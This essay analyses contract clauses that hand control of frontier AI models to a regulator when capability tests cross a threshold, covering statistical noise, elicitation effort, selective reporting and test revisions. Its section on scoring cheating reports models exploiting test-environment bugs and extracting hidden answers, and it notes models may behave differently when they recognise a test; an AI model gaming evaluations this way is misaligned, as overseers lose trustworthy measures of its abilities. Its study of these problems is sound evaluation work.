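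A trigger set at five successes in ten would have left Anthropic in control in April and removed it in May. Ten attempts are too few for the usual method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that this method makes intervals from small tests too narrow, and recommends the Wilson interval among others. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 11 to 60 per cent for the first checkpoint and 31 to 83 per cent for the second. The intervals overlap, and both include the 50 per cent trigger. If both checkpoints finished the attack about half the time, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

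The two checkpoints probably were not equally able. The newer one also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the older one had never finished it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also describes the newer one as much stronger. The overlapping intervals mean only that ten attempts alone can't establish a difference. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because every attempt was on the same network and they don't account for how results might vary on other networks.

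A perfect score can also make a result look more certain than it is. In a separate set of shorter exercises, AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero. But if the six are treated as a random sample of long tasks, the Wilson interval includes true pass rates as low as 61 per cent.

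METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

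Suppose a contract had moved control at a time horizon of 16 hours. Anthropic would have lost control if the contract used METR's best estimate for Mythos Preview, but kept it if the whole interval had to lie above 16, since the lower end was 8.5. A more cautious contract might have moved control whenever the interval reached 16. That rule would have transferred control over both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR (2026) reported in January a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same post, a co-author of the original time-horizon paper wrote that, for all they knew, the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR designed the measure to follow a trend across models whose horizons differ by factors of thousands. An error of a factor of two matters little for that purpose, but it matters a great deal to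 a developer whose model is near the threshold.

### When a noisy trigger is still worth having

An unreliable trigger may still be better than no trigger, because without one the parties must give the decision permanently to one side. Let q be the probability that a new model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model and W the loss from withholding a safe one. The trigger's false-positive rate is a and its false-negative rate is b.

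If the developer always decides and always releases, the expected loss is qL. If the counterparty always decides and always withholds, it is (1 − q)W. With a trigger, a dangerous model is released only when the test misses it, and a safe model is withheld only when the test raises a false alarm, so the expected loss is qbL + (1 − q)aW. The trigger beats developer control if the expected loss from false alarms is less than the expected loss it avoids by stopping dangerous releases, or (1 − q)aW < q(1 − b)L. It beats permanent outside control if the expected loss from missed dangerous models is less than the expected loss it avoids by allowing safe releases, or qbL < (1 − q)(1 − a)W.

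In an example with invented numbers, one model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and withholding a safe one causes a loss of 5. Safe models pass 45 per cent of tasks in the long run and dangerous ones pass 55 per cent. The expected loss is 10 if the developer always has control and 4.5 if an outside party always does. If control moves to the outside party only when a model passes at least 25 of 50 tasks, it moves wrongly for 28 per cent of safe models and fails to move for 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The expected loss is then about 3.2, so even with these error rates the trigger does better than either fixed arrangement.

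The trigger's advantage depends on these numbers, though. With only ten tasks and a line at five, the expected loss is about 4.8, and leaving the regulator in charge permanently would be slightly better. With 50 tasks and the other numbers unchanged, the trigger is the best of the three options only if between about 2 and 15 per cent of models are dangerous. If danger is rarer than that, false alarms cause too much loss and the developer should keep control. If danger is more common, or if the loss from a dangerous release is above about 164 instead of 100, the dangerous models that the test misses cause too much loss and the regulator should have permanent control. On these assumptions, people who expect a single mistaken release to be catastrophic should prefer permanent outside control or a much better test to a noisy trigger.

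The illustration assumes that models come in two kinds, that task results are independent, and that everyone measures losses on the same scale. It also assumes that a developer in control always releases and a counterparty in control always withholds. A competent regulator would allow the release of some safe models, which would reduce the losses under both the trigger and permanent outside control. The illustration also ignores the cost of testing and assumes that a higher pass rate means more danger. No one has good estimates of q or L for real models, so the numbers show how the comparison works but are not a basis for choosing a threshold.

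### Running the test until it gives the right answer

If the developer runs the 50-task test five times, with fresh tasks each time, and reports only the lowest score, it loses control only when all five scores reach the line. False alarms almost disappear, but about two thirds of dangerous models don't trigger the transfer, because one score below the line by chance is enough to prevent it. The expected loss rises to about 6.7, well above the 4.5 of permanent outside control. Even three runs make the trigger the worse choice. The developer can do this without falsifying any results.

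A regulator that could run the test five times and use the highest score would miss almost no dangerous models but withhold about four fifths of the safe ones. With these numbers, the expected loss is only 3.7, because the loss from withholding a safe model is relatively small. The table gives the expected losses, calculated from unrounded error rates.

| Arrangement | Safe models withheld | Dangerous models released | Expected loss |
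|---|---|---|---|
| Developer always decides | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Counterparty always decides | 100% | 0% | 4.5 |
| One test of 10 tasks | 50% | 26% | 4.8 |
| One test of 50 tasks | 28% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Five tests of 50, lowest reported | 0.2% | 67% | 6.7 |
| Five tests of 50, highest reported | 81% | 0.03% | 3.7 |
| Five tests of 50, all pooled | 6% | 5% | 0.8 |
| One test of 500 tasks | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.2 |

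With the same five tests, the loss is 6.7 if the developer picks one to report and 0.8 if the parties pool them all. Selective reporting hides the valuable evidence from the extra runs.

Rerunning the same tasks would give the developer less room to lower its score than this, because scores would tend to vary less than they do on fresh tasks. The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For the agent that averaged 23.9 per cent, choosing the worst of ten runs would have lowered the score by 2.5 points. That drop is modest, but it would matter to a developer whose model is just over the threshold.

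### Making the errors smaller

Using more tasks reduces both kinds of error. To hold each to about 5 per cent in the illustration, the parties would need roughly 270 independent tasks. If safe models passed 48 per cent of tasks and dangerous ones 52 per cent, they would need about 1,700. Government AI institutes recommend this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Doing it before signing would at least show the parties whether their threshold requires more precision than they can achieve.

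Long, realistic tasks are expensive to build, and someone has to pay experts to attempt them for comparison. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reported significantly tighter intervals for recent models as a result. METR runs each task six times, and although the thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. If a launch is three weeks away, that leaves little time to repeat a disputed test.

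A margin around the threshold takes fewer resources, but it mostly exchanges one error for the other. Suppose the contract moved control only when a model with a true rate of 50 per cent would score that high less than 5 per cent of the time. On 50 tasks, this requires at least 32 passes. False alarms become very rare, but the test misses about 87 per cent of the dangerous models, and the expected loss is about 8.8, hardly better than leaving the developer in charge. If the contract instead moved control unless the score was improbably low by the same 5 per cent standard, the developer would keep control only with 18 passes or fewer, and the expected loss would be about 4.0. The rules differ only when the result is uncertain, from 19 to 31 passes, where the first leaves control with the developer and the second moves it.

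The parties could leave control with the developer at 18 passes or fewer, transfer it at 32 or more, and require a larger test for anything in between. Most models near the threshold would need the larger test, so the contract would have to specify who controls the model in the meantime.

Comparing the model with another one on the same tasks can also help. If the same tasks are hard for both, an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores, and much of the luck cancels out in the difference between them. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results reduces the variance of the difference by a third. A contract could therefore move control when a new model clearly outperforms one that the parties have already agreed is close to dangerous. In practice, METR has found that intervals for comparisons are only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

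The simplest remedy for selective reporting is to register every run before it starts and count them all. The registration would name the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the rule for combining the scores. The contract can't forbid reruns, because honest testers need them. METR often has to restart runs when its equipment fails or a task turns out to be broken, and it rescores runs in which the model cheated. A developer could cite the same reasons to discard an unwelcome score. The international network asks evaluators who revise their procedure to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The contract could also require the tester to justify discarding a run before learning its score, and to keep the discarded run for the other side to inspect.

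The contract itself has to state these rules. A reference to "accepted statistical practice" would not settle much, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The contract also needs rules for how much effort testers put into bringing out the model's ability, because two teams that both register every run can still reach different scores.

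### Bargaining after a mistake

An economist might reply that a wrong transfer need not last. If the regulator gains control of a safe model, the developer can offer more evidence, tighter safeguards or other concessions in return for permission to release it. Anthropic did roughly this after the June suspension and had both models back within nineteen days. If bargaining reliably corrects mistakes, the trigger only determines where bargaining starts, and some noise is tolerable.

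Renegotiation corrects false positives much better than false negatives. A developer that loses control of a safe model knows about the loss and has a strong reason to seek new terms. When a dangerous model scores below the threshold, the developer is satisfied and the regulator may not know that anything went wrong, so nobody asks to renegotiate until the harm occurs.

Easy renegotiation may even weaken the case for the trigger. Suppose bargaining recovers four fifths of the loss whenever a safe model is withheld. In the illustration, the trigger's expected loss then falls from 3.2 to 2.2. Permanent outside control withholds more safe models, so bargaining reduces its expected loss more, from 4.5 to 0.9. If developers can easily regain permission to deploy safe models, it makes sense to start with the regulator in control.

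The reply weakens further when the people at risk take no part in the bargain, because the two parties weigh only their own gains and losses. If the counterparty is a business partner with a share of the revenue, both may prefer to release a dangerous model and split the proceeds, while the victims of a cyberattack bear most of the harm. Bargaining would then reverse a correct transfer. A contract could guard against this by letting the parties return control only after the model scores below the line on a new, registered test. That test would have to be much larger than the first, since a dangerous model has about a one in five chance of scoring below the line on any new set of 50 tasks.

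## How much does the result depend on how hard the tester tries?

Using more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for a tester who gave the model poor tools or stopped it too early. For example, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in some of its attempts. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished the attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every attempt at 10 million could probably run the test a thousand times and truthfully report that the model never finished.

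### What the tester can change

Elicitation begins with the prompt, which might describe the replica network's layout, ask the model to plan before acting, and be worded so that the model does not refuse. Testers also choose the tools in the harness, such as a program that scans the network for other machines, and decide how the harness manages the model's memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long attack the harness must delete the oldest text or have the model summarize it.

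The tester then decides how many attempts to allow and how much computing to spend on each. A better harness and more attempts can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. After another team built a new harness, the same model exploited 71 per cent of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

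With more work, the tester can train the model on solved hacking exercises, or use a version that the developer never trained to refuse dangerous requests. Even a small amount of computing time may improve the result. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), an agent that initially solved 58 per cent of a set of exercises improved significantly with the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. An attacker could use that time to adapt the agent or run it for longer.

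Any of these changes might raise a score, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best combination. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between that score and the one a better effort would produce.

### The same model with different scores

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published both scores on the same day in September 2026. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used features OpenAI had designed for its models, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves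 and summarized long histories.

The higher score also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness, far above its best result on the first. Good elicitation here depended on knowing how OpenAI had designed the model to work, which a regulator's testers might not know.

OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted its oldest moves as the game went on. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wanted a higher score, so its engineers looked for the cause of the low one. If a high score would have meant losing control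 of the company's next release, they would have had no reason to look. Nobody could have accused them of cheating by reporting the low score either, because ARC Prize uses the official harness to compare every developer's models on equal terms.

Astra did better with more attempts and money on FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's set of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two in the official run, which allowed one attempt at each problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It solved five with larger budgets, different setups and repeated attempts. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

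AISI has found the same sensitivity in hacking tests, which, unlike puzzle games and pure mathematics, are dangerous-capability evaluations. It estimates that the best models' time horizon is about two hours when each attempt may use 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when each may use 50 million. These estimates are set at an 80 per cent success rate, whereas METR uses 50 per cent. If a contract transferred control over deployment at a time horizon of eight hours, the choice of token budget alone would determine whether the transfer happened.

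The larger budget is inexpensive and easy to use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the highest at under $60. On longer attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the operator. Even 50 million may be too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it studied on AISI's shorter hacking exercises were still improving at that limit.

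A bigger token budget does not always help, though. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on a set of medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On a programming test where evaluators already allowed about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. If that is right, disputes over the budget will probably be worse for hacking triggers than for biological ones, because a model usually can't test its own biological advice.

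### What success and failure prove

In the launch dispute, the regulator's report of a successful attack is better evidence than the developer's report of a failed one. The regulator can give the judge a complete record of the attack, and an expert can check that the commands work. The developer can show only that its own attempts failed. If the clause depends on whether the model can carry out the attack at all, even many failed attempts do not contradict a genuine success.

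FrontierMath Erdős makes the difference unusually clear because a computer program checks every proof. A valid proof shows that a system can solve a problem, however many attempts it took, but Astra's failure on the other 63 problems is only weak evidence that it couldn't solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This doesn't show that Astra could have solved them, but anyone who had concluded from its failures that AI couldn't solve the problems would have been wrong within two months.

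When Mythos Preview first failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking such equipment. It had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that it had to cross first.

A success shows only what the model can do with the help it received. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right. With this feedback, answering again added 25 points to the score on a set of expert-level academic questions, compared with 9 points without it. A hacker gets this feedback anyway, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would often have no quick way to tell which of several answers was right, so a regulator that supplied the feedback in a biological test could overstate the danger.

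A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test was easier than the real task. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses a hacking test that shows the model the section of code containing the flaw. A model that cannot exploit a flaw with that help will probably not find and exploit one unaided. A failure is also stronger evidence if raising the budget no longer improves the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that scores can level off because of the test's restrictions.

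The contract could also set a condition that is easier to establish. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators who are worried about misuse only have to be better at finding what a model can do than the people who might misuse it. Being able to train the model further and to use versions without safety training may give them that advantage. A clause might therefore depend on whether a criminal group with $100,000 and a month could get the model to carry out the attack. Evaluators could judge this reasonably well, at least while the model's weights stay secret. They would have far more trouble judging what a foreign intelligence service could do, because they may be unable to match or even estimate its resources.

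*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so failing one is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

### Effort that the other side cannot see

Economists call effort of this kind a hidden action, because the other party sees the result but not the effort behind it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. On that pattern, the model would score about 17.5 per cent with 10 million tokens and 23 per cent with 20 million. If control transferred at a 20 per cent success rate, the developer could keep it by choosing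 10 million tokens, which would also save a few dollars per attempt. A regulator that wanted control would choose 20 million, and each side could defend its choice.

Publishing test conditions reveals some of this. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers present their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, and AISI wants evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. The regulator could then see that the developer had stopped at 10 million tokens, but would find it much harder to see that a harness did not suit the model. ARC Prize's testing code is public, yet Sol's low scores puzzled even OpenAI until its engineers found the two settings responsible.

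### Fixing the protocol

The parties could write the whole procedure into the contract, including the tasks, prompts, harness, number of attempts and budget. The judge would then only have to check that the tester had followed it. But the list has to be complete. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on its reasoning setting, so a contract that left out that setting would give the developer a lot of control over the score.

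Even a fixed budget can be open to dispute. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran its test, so Epoch calculated the model's spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. They recalculated every cost and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. They also note that the model had been given the wrong balance during the test and might have worked differently with the correct one.

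Nobody lost anything by that correction, but it would have mattered if a contract had transferred control at three solutions. The developer would have said that the third solution cost too much, and the regulator would have replied that the model might have finished within $300 if it had been told how little of its budget was left. A limit in tokens would at least have avoided the question of prices.

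A fixed protocol makes the score verifiable, but the score leaves out whatever a better effort would have found. AISI accepts this in some of its own work, where it says that its limit of 2.5 million tokens "artificially lowers success rates". The limit lets AISI compare models, and without it the success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. The limit is sensible for following a trend, but an attacker has no reason to observe it. Newer models also tend to gain more from larger token budgets, so a limit that seemed generous when the parties signed may understate capabilities by more with each new model.

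### Promising reasonable effort

A more flexible clause could require the developer to make reasonable efforts to bring out the model's abilities. Buyers of companies make similar promises when part of the price depends on how the business does after the sale. The buyer controls the work that determines whether it has to pay more, much as the developer controls the testing that determines whether it loses authority.

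Courts enforce such promises. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in April 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash, as Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* recounts. It agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached certain milestones. It reached none. Arnold & Porter (2026) mention at least one innocent explanation, which is that the US Food and Drug Administration had changed the route to approval for some of these devices. A Delaware judge nevertheless ruled in 2024 that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts and had defrauded the sellers, and she awarded them more than $1 billion.

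The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), but it reversed the ruling on the first milestone, which rested on an implied duty of good faith, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers. A regulator would do well to get the developer's promise in writing rather than rely on a court to imply one.

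So a judge can sometimes establish how hard a company tried, even though effort is the standard example of something a court can't verify. But the final judgment came almost seven years after the sale, and the sellers wanted only money. If a court ruled that a developer had tested too lightly, it still wouldn't know what a proper test would have found. The contract would have to say what happens next, for instance that the regulator holds control until someone completes a proper test.

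The judge also needs a standard for the developer's effort. Some sale contracts have what Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, calls "inward-facing" clauses, which measure the buyer's effort against its usual practice with its own products. An AI contract could require the developer to test for dangerous abilities with the same skill, harness and budget that it uses to get an impressive score for a launch. The developer's announcements would supply much of the evidence. For example, OpenAI publicly advises customers to retain a model's reasoning between steps, so it would struggle to defend a hacking test that discarded the reasoning.

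Developers' current promises are looser than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer promises to use prompting, extra training and tools to avoid underestimating a model. The review gave it half marks on this point because the developer had not tied its effort to what attackers might do. Even a strict clause would only let others verify the developer's effort, and a diligent developer can still miss an ability that an attacker later finds.

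### Letting someone else try

A regulator with the right to run its own tests depends less on the developer's good faith. Its testers want to find the ability, and if they succeed, they will have a record that the judge can examine. The developer can respond by pointing to a hint or a leaked password in that record, which is much easier for a judge to assess than whether somebody tried hard enough. To keep the testers from giving the model too much help, the contract could limit them to the money, tools and information that the attacker named in the clause could obtain, and require them to hand over their failed attempts.

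The value of this right to test depends on how much access the regulator has to the model and how well it understands how the model works. If the regulator's testers don't find a capability, that is no stronger evidence of its absence than the developer's own failure to find it. The developer then keeps control, even though both may have missed the capability.

The parties could also pay outsiders to demonstrate the ability. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to teams using AI. The AI teams placed in the top 5 per cent of the first, which had 400 teams, and the top 10 per cent of the second, which had 8,000. The prizes totalled $7,500. The paper proposes standing "elicitation bounties". A bounty gives people with no stake in the release a reason to try hard, and the winner has to produce the evidence.

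An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if a criminal could earn far more than the prize from the same discovery. Contestants also need access to the model, which is a problem before release if the model may be dangerous. The Singapore Consensus warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A bounty would be easier to offer on a model already on sale, and a successful claim could still give the regulator the authority to restrict or withdraw the model.

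## What becomes of the trigger when the test changes or wears out?

Suppose a developer and a regulator sign a contract in late 2025 that transfers control of a model to the regulator once its 50 per cent time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches five hours. The developer's model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's task suite, so the developer keeps control. In January 2026 METR releases a new suite and reports a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model. The regulator now claims control, although nobody has altered the model. In March METR corrects a statistical mistake, which according to METR (2026) lowers recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. A reduction of just over 6 per cent would put Opus 4.5 back below five hours, and the developer would want control back.

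These differences are small beside METR's statistical intervals, but under the contract one party or the other has to have control.

### How METR gets a number of hours

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, and where it has no reliable human time, it relies on an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. On that curve, the model's chance of completing a task is

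1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With h at five hours and β at 1, the model should complete a one-hour task 83 per cent of the time and a ten-hour task a third of the time.

In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which AISI developed. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, the horizon was 270 minutes, so the software probably did not cause the rise to 320. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones,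 and it accepts that this has slightly changed what it measures.

METR's March correction fixed an error in its curve-fitting program and did not change the tasks. The program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the error had lengthened the horizons of the strongest models.

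A model's measured horizon can also fall when its performance improves. In one check, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, more than it really had. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to stay flat to account for failures on easy tasks. If a contract transferred authority at a horizon of ten hours, a developer could have kept control by making its model more reliable on easy tasks. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a drop this large, probably because it was the closest to the limit of what the suite can measure, but a contract about dangerous capability is mostly meant for models near that limit.

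### Scoring a model that cheats

The contract also has to define what counts as completing a task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

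METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. With a contract threshold of 24 or even 48 hours, the developer would have kept control under METR's normal rule and lost it under either of the others.

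A contract that adopts METR's whole procedure includes the normal rule. The dispute arises if the parties write only "a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours", or if somebody else runs the test. They should choose the rule according to the danger they are worried about. Copying a hidden answer is no evidence that a model can carry out a long research project, but finding a hole in the test environment is some evidence that it can hack. Marking every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced a more useful result.

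METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This was a reasonable way for experts to decide, but a judge applying a numerical clause would have had three numbers that METR itself did not trust. The problem may affect other models too. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item and so a weak source, reports that an earlier OpenAI model measured 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when its cheating counted.

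### Leaks, ceilings and faulty tasks

A test leaks when its tasks or answers get into a model's training data. The model's score can then rise without any gain in ability, which leads to false positives. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

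It is often hard to tell whether a leak has affected a score. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the gap came from a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorized those few. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of work and that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. That explanation is plausible, but a regulator and a developer with a clause triggered at ten hours would each have had reason to contest it.

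A test can also saturate, which means that the best models pass nearly all of it and it can no longer measure how much better one is than another. METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May. None of the suite's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so a clause set at 40 hours would depend on extending the curve past the longest task.

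The five-hour clause would remain usable for much longer despite saturation. METR's suite can still show with fair confidence that a model is above five hours, even if it cannot show whether the true figure is 20 hours or 50. If models do become dangerous at five hours, it doesn't matter that every new model passes the threshold, because the regulator should then have control over all of them. Saturation is a bigger problem for thresholds near the top of the scale, where drafters tend to put them when they want a trigger that only a future model will meet.

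A faulty task can reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had test cases that rejected correct solutions. If a contract had set its threshold at 90 per cent, a model that solved every problem correctly might have stayed below it, while a model that had memorized the expected answers could have passed. OpenAI stopped relying on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited too.

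Epoch AI found faults on a similar scale in FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, and in June 2026 released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the corrected version, and Epoch declared that tier saturated. The corrected tier would therefore have been useful as a trigger for about three months.

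METR's suite may have a less visible fault in its task lengths. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and calculates that about one in five of its estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels indicate, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, although METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

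A developer that wants a low score has no reason to report a task that rejects correct answers, and a regulator that wants control has no reason to report a leaked task. The contract could let either side challenge a task, but only before anyone scores the model in dispute.

### Freezing the test or letting someone update it

The parties could attach a copy of the test to the contract and use that version for as long as the contract lasts. The judge would then know which test applied, and nobody could move the threshold by revising the tasks. In the opening example, Opus 4.5 would have stayed at 4 hours 49 minutes and the developer would have kept control.

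But a frozen test gets worse with time. More of its tasks leak, models approach its ceiling, and the parties have to keep using a test with known errors. On the old METR suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times on the new one. Somebody also has to keep the old software running after its developers have stopped working on it.

The contract could instead refer to whichever version of the test METR currently uses. That would keep the test in better condition, but it would give METR some power over who controls the model. METR says it updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria, which is acceptable in research meant to follow a trend. In a contract, adding a few tasks that suit one company's model could take away that company's right to release it. METR could do this unintentionally, and both parties would have a reason to lobby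 METR about the next version.

The contract could distinguish between correcting a mistake and changing what the test measures. METR's March fix was a correction, because it made the calculation match the method METR had described. The parties could accept such corrections automatically. The January suite changed what the test measures, so it would require a new threshold. The parties should also agree in advance on whether a correction can undo a transfer. Neither side could rely on a determination if any correction could reverse it, but a ban on reversals might let a regulator keep control for years because of an arithmetical error. A workable compromise might be to apply each correction only to models the developer has not yet released.

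### Carrying the threshold over

If the test changes, the parties can re-score old models to find where the old threshold falls on the new scale. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It said it left out some of the others because they were no longer publicly available. A contract that relies on re-scoring should therefore require the developer to keep its older models available for testing.

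Horizons changed by different proportions for different models, so the two sets of scores don't give a single conversion rate. For each of several models that METR measured on both suites, the table shows where five hours on the old scale would fall on the new one if every model's horizon had changed in the same proportion as that model's.

| Model used for the conversion | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Five hours becomes |
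|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3 h 14 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 5 h 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 5 h 52 min |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 6 h 26 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 7 h 45 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 5 h 32 min |

Converting the threshold with the model closest to it, here Opus 4.5 itself, makes more sense than converting it with GPT-4. Few people would choose GPT-4 for a threshold more than fifty times its own horizon. At its own rate, Opus 4.5 would stay below the threshold, at 5 hours 20 minutes against 5 hours 32. But for the next model, the regulator could argue for the rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the developer for the rate from GPT-5, which give thresholds nearly two and a half hours apart. The parties could avoid this argument by choosing the reference models and the formula when they sign.

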